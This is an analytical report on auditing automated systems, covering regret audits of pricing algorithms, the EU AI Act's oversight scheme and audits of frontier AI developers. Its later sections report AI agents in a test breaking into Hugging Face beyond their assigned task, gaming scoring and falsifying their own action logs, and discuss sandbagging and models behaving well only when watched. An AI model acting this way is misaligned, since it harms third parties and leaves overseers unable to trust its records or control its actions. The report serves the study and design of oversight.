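### Hidden costs

The auditor may not know what a product costs the seller, so the audit uses whichever cost within a plausible range gives the seller the lowest regret. If the shop's product might cost 6 instead of 4, the audit uses 6. On a busy day, a price of 10 then earns 4 × 20 = 80 and a price of 8 earns 2 × 40 = 80, so charging 10 produces no regret.

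The two simulated programs benefited from the same problem. The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 per round using its true cost of 0.10, but at about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.30. If the auditor had set the limit at 0.006 and considered a cost of 0.30 plausible, the seller would have passed while charging 20% too much.

Hartline and colleagues propose that the regulator investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry, and suggest that vendors could be required to log the costs their customers enter. A log would not help against a seller who enters a false cost. Wholesale prices would give the auditor a fairly narrow range of reasonable costs for petrol, but the range for a hotel room or a software subscription could be so wide that almost any seller would pass the audit.

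### High prices despite a passed test

The weaker test has a more serious flaw than the busy-day example suggests. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which both sellers pass it, yet both charge more than the equilibrium price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than in any equilibrium. One seller uses a common type of program that favours whichever price would have earned the most over all past rounds. The other exploits this to steer the program towards high prices. Neither seller has private information about demand, so an auditor could not fix the problem by looking for it. This is a strong argument for testing calibrated regret instead.

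*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that one seller can pass even the stronger test while prices stay close to the monopoly level. In the basic model, every buyer chooses the cheaper of two sellers, so competition should push the price down to cost. The first seller installs a program with no calibrated regret. The second then draws its prices from a fixed mix and never reacts to the first. With a suitable mix, prices stay high and both sellers profit. Neither program contains a threat to punish price cuts, though many economists had thought such threats necessary for collusion between sellers who price well. Numerical results suggest prices of at least 74% of the monopoly level.

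Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail their audit because, on most days, it could have earned more by undercutting the first. They also point out that prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers have no calibrated regret. This answers the objection only if the regulator audits both sellers. An auditor hired by the first seller would correctly report that the seller's program had passed, even though customers were still overpaying.

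The second seller also has a reasonable defence. Regret measures what it could have earned if its competitor's prices had stayed the same, but the competitor's program would have learned from a price cut and lowered its own price, so the second seller chose well for its own profits. Hartline and colleagues regard setting prices in anticipation of such reactions as collusion. American courts generally do not, and in 1988 the judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could make a company price its goods as if its rivals would not respond. The regret audit is one possible answer, since a court could use it to check whether a firm had obeyed. Legislators would still have to decide that a seller who charges a steady high price, with or without software, has done something wrong, which would be a large change in the law.

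### Who could see a whole market

An auditor hired by one seller sees only that seller's log. RealPage's monitor can look across many landlords, but only at what their common vendor does. An online marketplace such as eBay has prices and sales for every seller on its site, which makes it the easiest place to run a regret audit. However, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may itself gain from higher prices, and it lacks data on shops elsewhere.

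A competition authority is best placed to look for this harm, because it can seek records from every seller, including those that set prices by hand. The German authority already receives petrol prices from the whole country. If it also had wholesale costs, it could regularly repeat the economists' analysis and look for towns where margins rise after the last station starts to behave as if it had adopted a pricing algorithm. Margins can also rise for innocent reasons, such as a competitor closing, so the analysis would only identify towns to investigate. The authority could then demand logs and costs from every station in those towns. The same approach might work for other systems that interact, including AI agents that trade with one another, if somebody collected the records.

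Collecting prices is safer than publishing them immediately. Germany's public price data helps drivers find cheap petrol and has allowed outside economists to study the market, but it also lets each station's software detect a rival's price cut within minutes. An authority could give researchers the data after a delay without weakening oversight. If it delayed the data for everyone, the software would react more slowly, but drivers could no longer compare current prices, so stations would have less reason to cut them.

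## The EU AI Act: layers written into law

The EU's AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk AI among the company that builds a system, the organisation that uses it, and several public authorities. Its high-risk rules don't cover most pricing software, but they do cover tools that score benefit claimants, like those Rotterdam and Amsterdam tried. The main duties for these tools start only in December 2027, so any claim about how well the checks will work is a prediction based on the law's wording.

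If a city buys a program that scores welfare applicants and refers those with high scores to investigators, the software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. A city that develops the program itself is both.

### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply two years later. Six days before that deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Many older pages still give the original dates.

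| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly |

A system counts as "older" if the provider put it on the market or into service before the duties began. The provider can keep selling copies without meeting those duties. A company that releases a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years, and would have a reason not to redesign it, even to fix a fault.

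According to the amending regulation, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. The rules on national authorities had applied since August 2025, but the regulation does not give the number of the 27 member states that still lacked a working authority.

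### Which systems count as high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is part of certain products that need an outside safety assessment, or if Annex III of the Act lists its use. The list includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and when to reduce or reclaim them. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, also gives CV-sorting software as an example.

The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output. The hand-written rules that the Dutch student-grant agency used to assign risk points might fall outside that definition, although they discriminated in much the same way a trained model could.

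A provider may also decide that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the 2026 amendments left these conditions unchanged. They also kept the rule that a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using personal data, so the city's scoring tool cannot be exempt, though a program that only checks whether an application is complete might be.

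The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these distinctions by February 2026. They were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### The provider assesses itself

The provider of the welfare tool must run a risk management process throughout the tool's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act sets no limit on the gap between groups, so the provider chooses the limit until a standard sets one.

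The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information, so a provider would not have had to consider the harsh repayment rule in the Dutch childcare affair.

The training data must be sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine them for bias. Rotterdam would have struggled to defend its model, whose training data included only 52 people under 27. A provider may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias if other data would not be enough. The amendments extended this permission to deployers, so a city could test its own results. But nobody else may have access to the data, which seems to rule out giving them to an outside auditor under this provision.

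The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration that the system complies. This is a first-party audit, so it scores only 0 or 1 for independence.

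New York's law requires more independence for a hiring tool than the EU AI Act does, because the auditor must come from outside. The Act requires a far more substantial review, since a provider has to examine its data, design and errors, while New York's auditor only has to calculate a few ratios.

### Where an outside assessor is compulsory

Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a member state has approved to do such assessments. The following rules come from the European Commission's *Article 43* and the amending regulation.

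| System | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
| Welfare, hiring, education, credit and other listed uses except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, that fully follow official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems where standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
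| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

The provider of a biometric system can normally choose any notified body, which scores 2 for independence. State approval alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

The standards are late. Until they are published, providers of biometric systems cannot certify their own systems unless the Commission issues substitute specifications. Once the standards are published, a provider that follows them does not need an outside assessor, so their arrival could reduce the number of independent assessments.

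Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system afterwards. This is mostly a governance audit with some technical checks, and it would not by itself show what happens when a particular police force uses the system.

The Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to welfare and hiring tools without a new law. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will have little evidence on how well self-assessment is working unless some self-certified systems are also assessed independently.

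### The city's duties

Before the city starts using the tool, the provider must register it in an EU database. The city, as a public authority, must also register its own use. Much of this information is public, so journalists would no longer have to find out for themselves that the tool exists, although the provider and the city write the entries.

The city must follow the provider's instructions, keep the tool's logs and tell applicants that it uses the tool on them. It must also assign human overseers with the competence and authority to disagree with a score. The provider must design the tool so that these overseers can understand its limits and override it. These rules address the problem of reviewers who lack authority, but do less about reviewers who see only individual cases.

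The city must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights. In this assessment, it describes who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the tool, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The city could use the assessment to consider a harsh repayment rule that the provider had ignored. The European Commission's *Recital 96* extends the duty to private companies that provide public services, and to some banks and insurers.

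The city must complete the assessment before first using the system and update it when circumstances change. In similar cases, the city may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. This saves small cities work, but if 20 cities copy the provider's answers, the authority that receives their forms will learn little more than it would have from one, and all 20 cities will miss whatever the provider missed.

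### Incidents and the authorities behind them

After release, the provider must monitor how the tool performs and report any serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of it. A city that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authority at once. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination would therefore need a report even if nobody was physically hurt, unlike Waymo's early school bus violations.

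Public bodies can then step in, with different powers.

| Body | Role | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority, in each member state | Supervises most providers and deployers; receives incident reports and rights assessments | Documents, training data and, if necessary, source code; repairs or withdrawal |
| Fundamental-rights authorities, such as an equality body | Look for breaches of rights | Documents, through the market surveillance authority; whatever their own laws allow |
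| AI Office, part of the Commission | Supervises certain systems in place of national authorities | Inspections, access to systems, repairs and fines |
| AI Board, made up of member states' representatives | Coordinates and advises | Nothing |

A rights authority that cannot settle a question from documents can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. This is probably the most useful provision for a case like Rotterdam's, because it could let authorities follow up a warning about bias by measuring it, without two years of negotiation.

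A breach of most of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a city might pay no fine.

The AI Office's role grew in 2026. It is now solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks). It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform. If the welfare tool's provider had built it on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise the provider, and the national authority would supervise the city. If the provider had used another company's model, the national authority would supervise both.

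The AI Office may appoint outside auditors itself and recover its costs from companies that have broken the rules. An auditor appointed this way would score close to 3, the maximum, for independence. But the Office may use such auditors only for the systems it supervises, and it is not required to do so.

### If the provider claims an exemption

Suppose the provider describes the welfare tool as a completeness checker, although it also ranks applicants by how suspicious they appear. The provider must document why it considers the tool exempt, show this to an authority on request, and still register the tool in the EU database. Employers in New York can decide that the local law does not apply to them without recording that decision, so the European design should produce less null compliance.

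The 2026 amendments kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. The provider no longer has to include a short summary of its reasons or name the member states where the system is available, as the 2024 text required. A researcher will still see which exemption the provider relied on, but not the argument for it or where to look for the people affected.

If a market surveillance authority suspects that a system is wrongly classified, it can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply, according to the European Commission's *Article 80*. The authority can use the database to choose which systems to check, but someone still has to check them. A provider that thinks its software is not AI, or not on the list, does not register it. I don't expect every vendor to use this loophole, but these unregistered systems will be the hardest to find.

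A city can also create a high-risk system by accident. If it uses a general chatbot to rank claimants, it may become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. The chatbot's original maker would normally have to give the city documents and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

### If the fault appears in one city

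Suppose 20 cities use the tool, and each has 200 non-citizen applicants. In 19 of them, it flags 20% of citizens and 20% of non-citizens. In the last city, staff leave the income field blank for wages earned abroad, and the model treats a blank as suspicious. There it flags 20% of citizens but 60% of non-citizens.

Across all the cities, the tool flags (19 × 20% + 60%) / 20 = 22% of non-citizens. Under the version of the four-fifths rule that PwC used for Dutch home visits, the ratio is 20/22, or 0.91, well above the 0.8 threshold. In the city where the tool flags 60%, the ratio is 20/60, or 0.33. A provider that monitors only the pooled figures would see nothing wrong, and it could not have tested the tool on that city's way of filling in forms before release.

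The city is best placed to notice a breach, but only if it compares outcomes across groups. The duty to report incidents does not help until somebody recognises the breach. Applicants have a right to an explanation of the tool's role in a decision, but one explanation will not reveal the pattern. Most likely, the breach will be discovered when several similar complaints lead a rights authority to ask for a test, which could take years, judging by the Dutch record.

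A simple improvement would be to require the provider to monitor results separately for each deployer, or each city to publish its own rates every year. The Commission must issue guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027 and could recommend either measure.

### If two authorities disagree

When one country restricts a system and another objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction is justified. If it is, the other countries must act too. The Act gives the Commission six months to decide, which is a long wait for a claimant without an income, even though it is quick for a dispute between states.

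A disagreement with the AI Office works differently. A national authority that suspects a provider under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The Office must answer within four months and may decline if it gives reasons. If it declines, the national authority could still act against the city for the city's own breaches but could not take over the case against the provider.

Within one country, a market surveillance authority might accept the welfare tool while an equality body considers it discriminatory. The Act requires them to cooperate but doesn't specify whose view prevails. The equality body keeps its powers under other laws, so the tool could satisfy the AI Act and still be unlawful. That is an advantage of decentralised oversight, provided the equality body can get evidence. Since 2026, the Act has required the equality body to send its requests through the market surveillance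 authority, which must answer without undue delay. A staff shortage at that authority could therefore slow both bodies.

Sharing evidence may be harder still for online platforms. The amending regulation's explanatory text makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the first point of entry for assessing AI in very large platforms. In those audits, several audit firms gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. Under the same text, authorities may use information obtained under either the Digital Services Act or the AI Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

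### Civil-society auditors and the cost of the scheme

The Act gives charities, journalists and claimants' groups no formal auditing role. They can complain to a market surveillance authority and read the public part of the database. The official explanation of the rights assessment, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says only that deployers "could" involve stakeholders. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act also gives vetted researchers no right to request internal data.

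The main argument for giving outside groups a formal role is that they have found faults before. In the Netherlands, reporters and a foundation did much of the work of measuring bias. A right of access would let such groups start investigating when they suspect a fault, instead of after years of requests. They also have contact with claimants, and the provider does not pay them.

There are good objections. Welfare files contain private information, and a small charity may lack the skill to protect or analyse them. Campaigning groups choose cases that matter to their supporters and funders, so they would leave other cases unexamined. A group that relied on official accreditation might also become more careful about criticising the authority that granted it.

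Critics of the Act's cost would resist any new layer. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. The European Union concedes that the burden has been "heavier than expected", but attributes this to late standards and authorities rather than to the duties themselves. It puts no figure on the burden, so nobody can say whether the scheme costs more than the harm it might prevent.

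The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because most of the work the Act creates is writing records, which providers and deployers do about themselves, while civil-society auditors would mainly want to see results. A modest reform would let vetted groups ask a market surveillance authority for a technical test, as rights authorities already can. The authority could run the test and release only totals, as Amsterdam did for reporters, so private files would stay where they are. Companies would bear the cost only when somebody had given reasons for suspicion. The reform's main weakness is that it depends on market surveillance authorities being willing to test, and some countries have yet to set one up.

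## Frontier AI developers: outside auditors for systems that act

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models. Customers may use these models to draft letters, write software or rank job applicants. Increasingly, the models also work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and act on other computers.

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An auditor who examined only the products OpenAI sold would probably have missed the danger.

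### Why these companies need a different audit

A New York bias auditor looks at one tool with one purpose and calculates the same ratios every year. A frontier model has no fixed list of uses, so nobody can test them all. The company can also change how the model behaves without replacing it, for example by giving it a new tool or relaxing a filter. If a company releases a new model every two months and an audit takes four months, the report will describe a model the company has already replaced twice.

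A hiring tool can give an applicant the wrong score, but scoring is all it does. An agent may take hundreds of steps over several days, and its actions depend partly on what it finds on other people's computers. Agents can also affect one another, as pricing programs do.

Some of the risk arises before a model is released. Employees may use an internal version with broader permissions than the public one, and thieves may try to copy a model that no customer has seen. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, describes how an accurate audit of one part of a company can mislead about the rest. For example, a company might guard its public service well but leave the model's files exposed. A thief could then run the model without any of the company's safeguards. The proposal therefore recommends auditing the company as a whole.

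### What the proposal would examine

Outside auditors would check a company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would consider deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

The auditors would study computing hardware as well as models and management. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so if a company has 100,000 chips and its records account for the use of only 70,000, the auditors can ask whether the rest are training an undisclosed model. Interviews also help, because auditors can better judge how far to trust a document if they know who wrote it and under what pressure.

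Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. But they openly acknowledge that a short audit can establish little. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, each with different access for auditors and different conclusions they may draw.

| Level | Length and access | Example of a justified conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
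|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| 2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Faults in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
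| 3, high | Several years; all model internals, and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | The company obeys agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

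Suppose a company claims that its agents cannot leave their test environment. At level 1, the auditor could report that no agent got out during three weeks of trials. At level 2, the auditor could repeat the company's own containment tests and ask security staff about past incidents. At level 3, the auditor could watch internal tests as they happened. The auditor could also rule out small test runs that the company was deliberately hiding, but only at level 4.

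The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels possibly several million dollars a year, though it presents these figures as very uncertain. In January 2026 it described level 1 as achievable and projected that level 2 would be ready by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon, so at that point nobody could yet carry out the kinds of audit most likely to detect deliberate deception.

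Independence requirements also become stricter at higher levels. A level 1 auditor mainly has to disclose conflicts of interest. At level 3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, which is one of the conditions for the top score on the 0-to-3 independence scale used throughout these cases.

Companies may fear that auditors will leak trade secrets. The proposal would let auditors work on company premises, or in secure computing environments where they cannot copy the model and the company cannot watch the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, but only with small systems that were not in public use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company.

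### Audits, tests, investigations and embedded evaluators

People often use "audit" for any outside scrutiny of an AI company. The table separates four activities that answer different questions.

| Activity | Question | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a company's claims | Did the company do what it said? | Risks about which the company has made no claim |
| Testing a model | What can this model do, and what does it tend to do? | Other models, and how staff use them |
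| Investigating an incident | What happened, and why? | Faults that have not yet caused an incident |
| Embedding evaluators | What is happening inside the company now? | Whatever the evaluators stop questioning as they get used to the company |

In tests before release, the British and American governments' testing bodies found safety problems in models, and the developers fixed them. But a good test result for one model doesn't show that the company secures its other models or listens to its own staff. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access like an employee's, could notice such failures sooner. But working so closely with the staff could make the evaluator reluctant to criticise them.

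### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

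| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins, according to METR |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were responsible |
| 29 July | Outside investigators start work at OpenAI |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report |

Fortune (2026) puts the start on 9 July, when the agents were already communicating.

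Hugging Face, the victim, identified the attack before the developer made the connection. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own detection system, which uses AI to separate real alarms from routine noise, revealed the intrusion. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face closed the weakness, replaced the credentials and informed the police.

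OpenAI made the connection almost by accident when it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials found during an investigation of its own systems and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told Reuters that the agency's report of a several-day delay contained inaccuracies but did not identify them, according to Smith in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. In its own disclosure, OpenAI states that its security team found unusual activity but does not say when.

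Like the Austin school district with its bus cameras, Hugging Face had evidence that did not come from the company at fault, in this case a log of more than 17,000 events. But it was unusually well equipped for a victim. A small business might not have noticed the intrusion, or might have had nobody able to reconstruct it.

Safety filters on commercial AI models also hindered the investigation. They blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the log because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company had to use a freely available model on its own computers.

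An audit of OpenAI might have given an earlier warning. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that staff had raised security concerns months before the break-in and that executives had pressed for faster testing. A level 2 auditor could have heard those concerns by interviewing security staff, but a level 1 auditor would mostly test the model and probably would not have heard them.

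### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

This was far more than an outsider could have obtained alone, but OpenAI set the period under investigation and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. It could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

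METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, roughly the January proposal's estimate for a whole level 1 audit. This arrangement does not quite fit the scale of independence. METR avoided the usual financial tie, but OpenAI could have refused it access, so a score of 3 would be too generous.

METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The Gujarat reform ended the auditors' dependence on fees from the plants, but an AI evaluator that accepts no fee can still depend on the company to invite it back.

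The evidence had another weakness not found in the earlier cases. The agents had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained some small-scale falsification. Auditors normally have to worry that a company has edited its logs, but here the agents did so without the company's approval. If METR and OpenAI's own investigators relied on those logs alone, both could miss the same falsifications. Comparing the logs with Hugging Face's separate log would be a useful check.

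Each record was also extremely long, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Some of METR's figures are therefore estimates.

METR has since called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also wants investigators to trace the cause, to particular training if possible, and judge whether the planned repairs would address it. The August investigation could not judge the repairs because they were out of scope. Waymo's school bus recall shows why repairs need checking, since its cars kept passing buses after the company had announced a correction. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic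 facts sooner. In October 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents.

### Conditions for evaluators inside a company

By September several AI companies had called for embedding outside evaluators. More than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation organisations responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

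- Evaluators must control what they write. AI companies must not own them, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the board. The company may remove only sensitive material, within a time limit.
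- Companies must not retaliate against critical evaluators by suing them or cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

In its August investigation, METR met some of these conditions by publishing its terms of access and taking no payment. But one small team did the work, using data that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, a broader right than the letter would allow.

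The letter asks for funding that would continue after a critical report, but does not settle who should pay. A central fund like Gujarat's would be one way to provide it. The letter also gives evaluators no power to stop a test or a release. An evaluator who saw agents escaping could warn the board, but only the company could switch the agents off. The signatories present embedding as a supplement to wider public scrutiny.

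### The dispute over whom to trust

METR's critics object to its personal connections. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead investigator of the break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Some critics dislike METR's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI.

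METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field say that AI research has always been a small community and that former employees of these companies are well qualified to evaluate their models. Both sides have a point, because few people can do this work and many of them know one another. Among the contributors to a November 2026 report on California's AI law, discussed below, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the state's emergency office.

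The alternatives have their own conflicts of interest. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients, but a commercial firm has a reason to keep those clients happy. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review one another's models. Competitors have the skill to do this and no wish to flatter each other, but few companies would show a rival their secrets.

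Personal ties seem a weaker reason for distrust than the company's control over what evaluators can see. Readers can allow for a marriage they know about, but they can't judge the effect of records the company never handed over. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the letter recommends, would help with personal ties. To get the records, evaluators would probably need a legal right of access.

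### What state law requires

California came closest to creating such a right with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). As passed in 2025, the act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

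Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it because they hold most of the technical knowledge, while public bodies have the power to verify their claims. The evidence should also help legislators write better laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Much depends on decisions officials have yet to make, including how detailed a company's framework must be and which incident reports need attention first. Singer and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen the organisations that could assess companies and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The act's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a company might not have to report a break-in that exposed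 only data. Similarly, the crash-reporting rules did not cover Waymo's early school bus violations.

### The White House accord

Federal arrangements are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

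The accord had no deadlines until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each will also announce by then how it plans to introduce controls, including ways to keep models from entering computer systems unexpectedly. The companies must have minimum internal standards for these controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

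Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for the internal standards against which those auditors could judge them. A company could therefore choose both its auditor and much of the test. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also leave open what the auditors may see, whether the public can read their reports, and what happens after a bad report. If the companies choose and pay their auditors in the usual way, the arrangement will score 2 for independence.

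The accord's supporters can say that it commits six competitors to the same basic steps without waiting for a divided Congress. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". But some companies were already taking some of the steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents.

The White House task force has also told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In September, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI published its own reporting framework, under which it would bring in outside auditors for complex cases. Following that framework is voluntary, but ordinary law still applies to the companies. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents'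 autonomy is no defence. A court could compel OpenAI to disclose records that METR never saw.

### What tests before release can miss

An agent may behave dangerously so rarely that tests do not reveal it. Suppose an auditor runs an agent 1,000 times and sees nothing wrong. That result is still reasonably compatible with dangerous behaviour in three runs in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing none. At that rate, if the company later runs 50,000 agents, about 150 could behave dangerously.

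Even this calculation is too optimistic for agents that can influence one another, because it treats every run as independent. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main communication channel within a few hours of its first message, and some later coordinated the work of hundreds. An auditor who ran the same agent 1,000 times in isolation would have learned little about this behaviour. Auditors would have to run large groups of agents together to find it, and contain them by means that do not depend on the agents' cooperation.

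The July test also shows that testing can be dangerous, since the agents harmed another company although no customer was using them. An auditor therefore needs to examine how a developer contains its tests before looking at the results. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered this test.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which could make reassuring results misleading. A model might hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it expects to be watched.

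*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors look for sandbagging from level 2 upwards, using access to the model's internals as well as its answers. This is sensible but only a partial solution, because the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues built, which also used the models' internals, performed much worse on new kinds of lie. Auditors could also study records of ordinary use inside the company, where a model would encounter fewer signs of a test.

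The agents in July knew that they were being scored but still did not behave well. They tried to guess what the scoring system would check and to make their records look acceptable. They wrongly expected one important check, which OpenAI had apparently not implemented. A model that knows it is being tested may therefore put its effort into satisfying the test, so an auditor should not assume that it will show its best behaviour.

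### Scarce expertise and conclusions that expire

The shortage of experts limits any large programme of audits. Gujarat had enough audit firms to assign them at random, but far fewer organisations can examine a frontier company's models, security, hardware and management, and perhaps none can do all four well. The January proposal would let a lead auditor hire specialists for each part and take responsibility for the whole. Some reformers also want governments to license private verifiers, which the next section examines. More auditors would not help much if companies could still pick the most lenient one.

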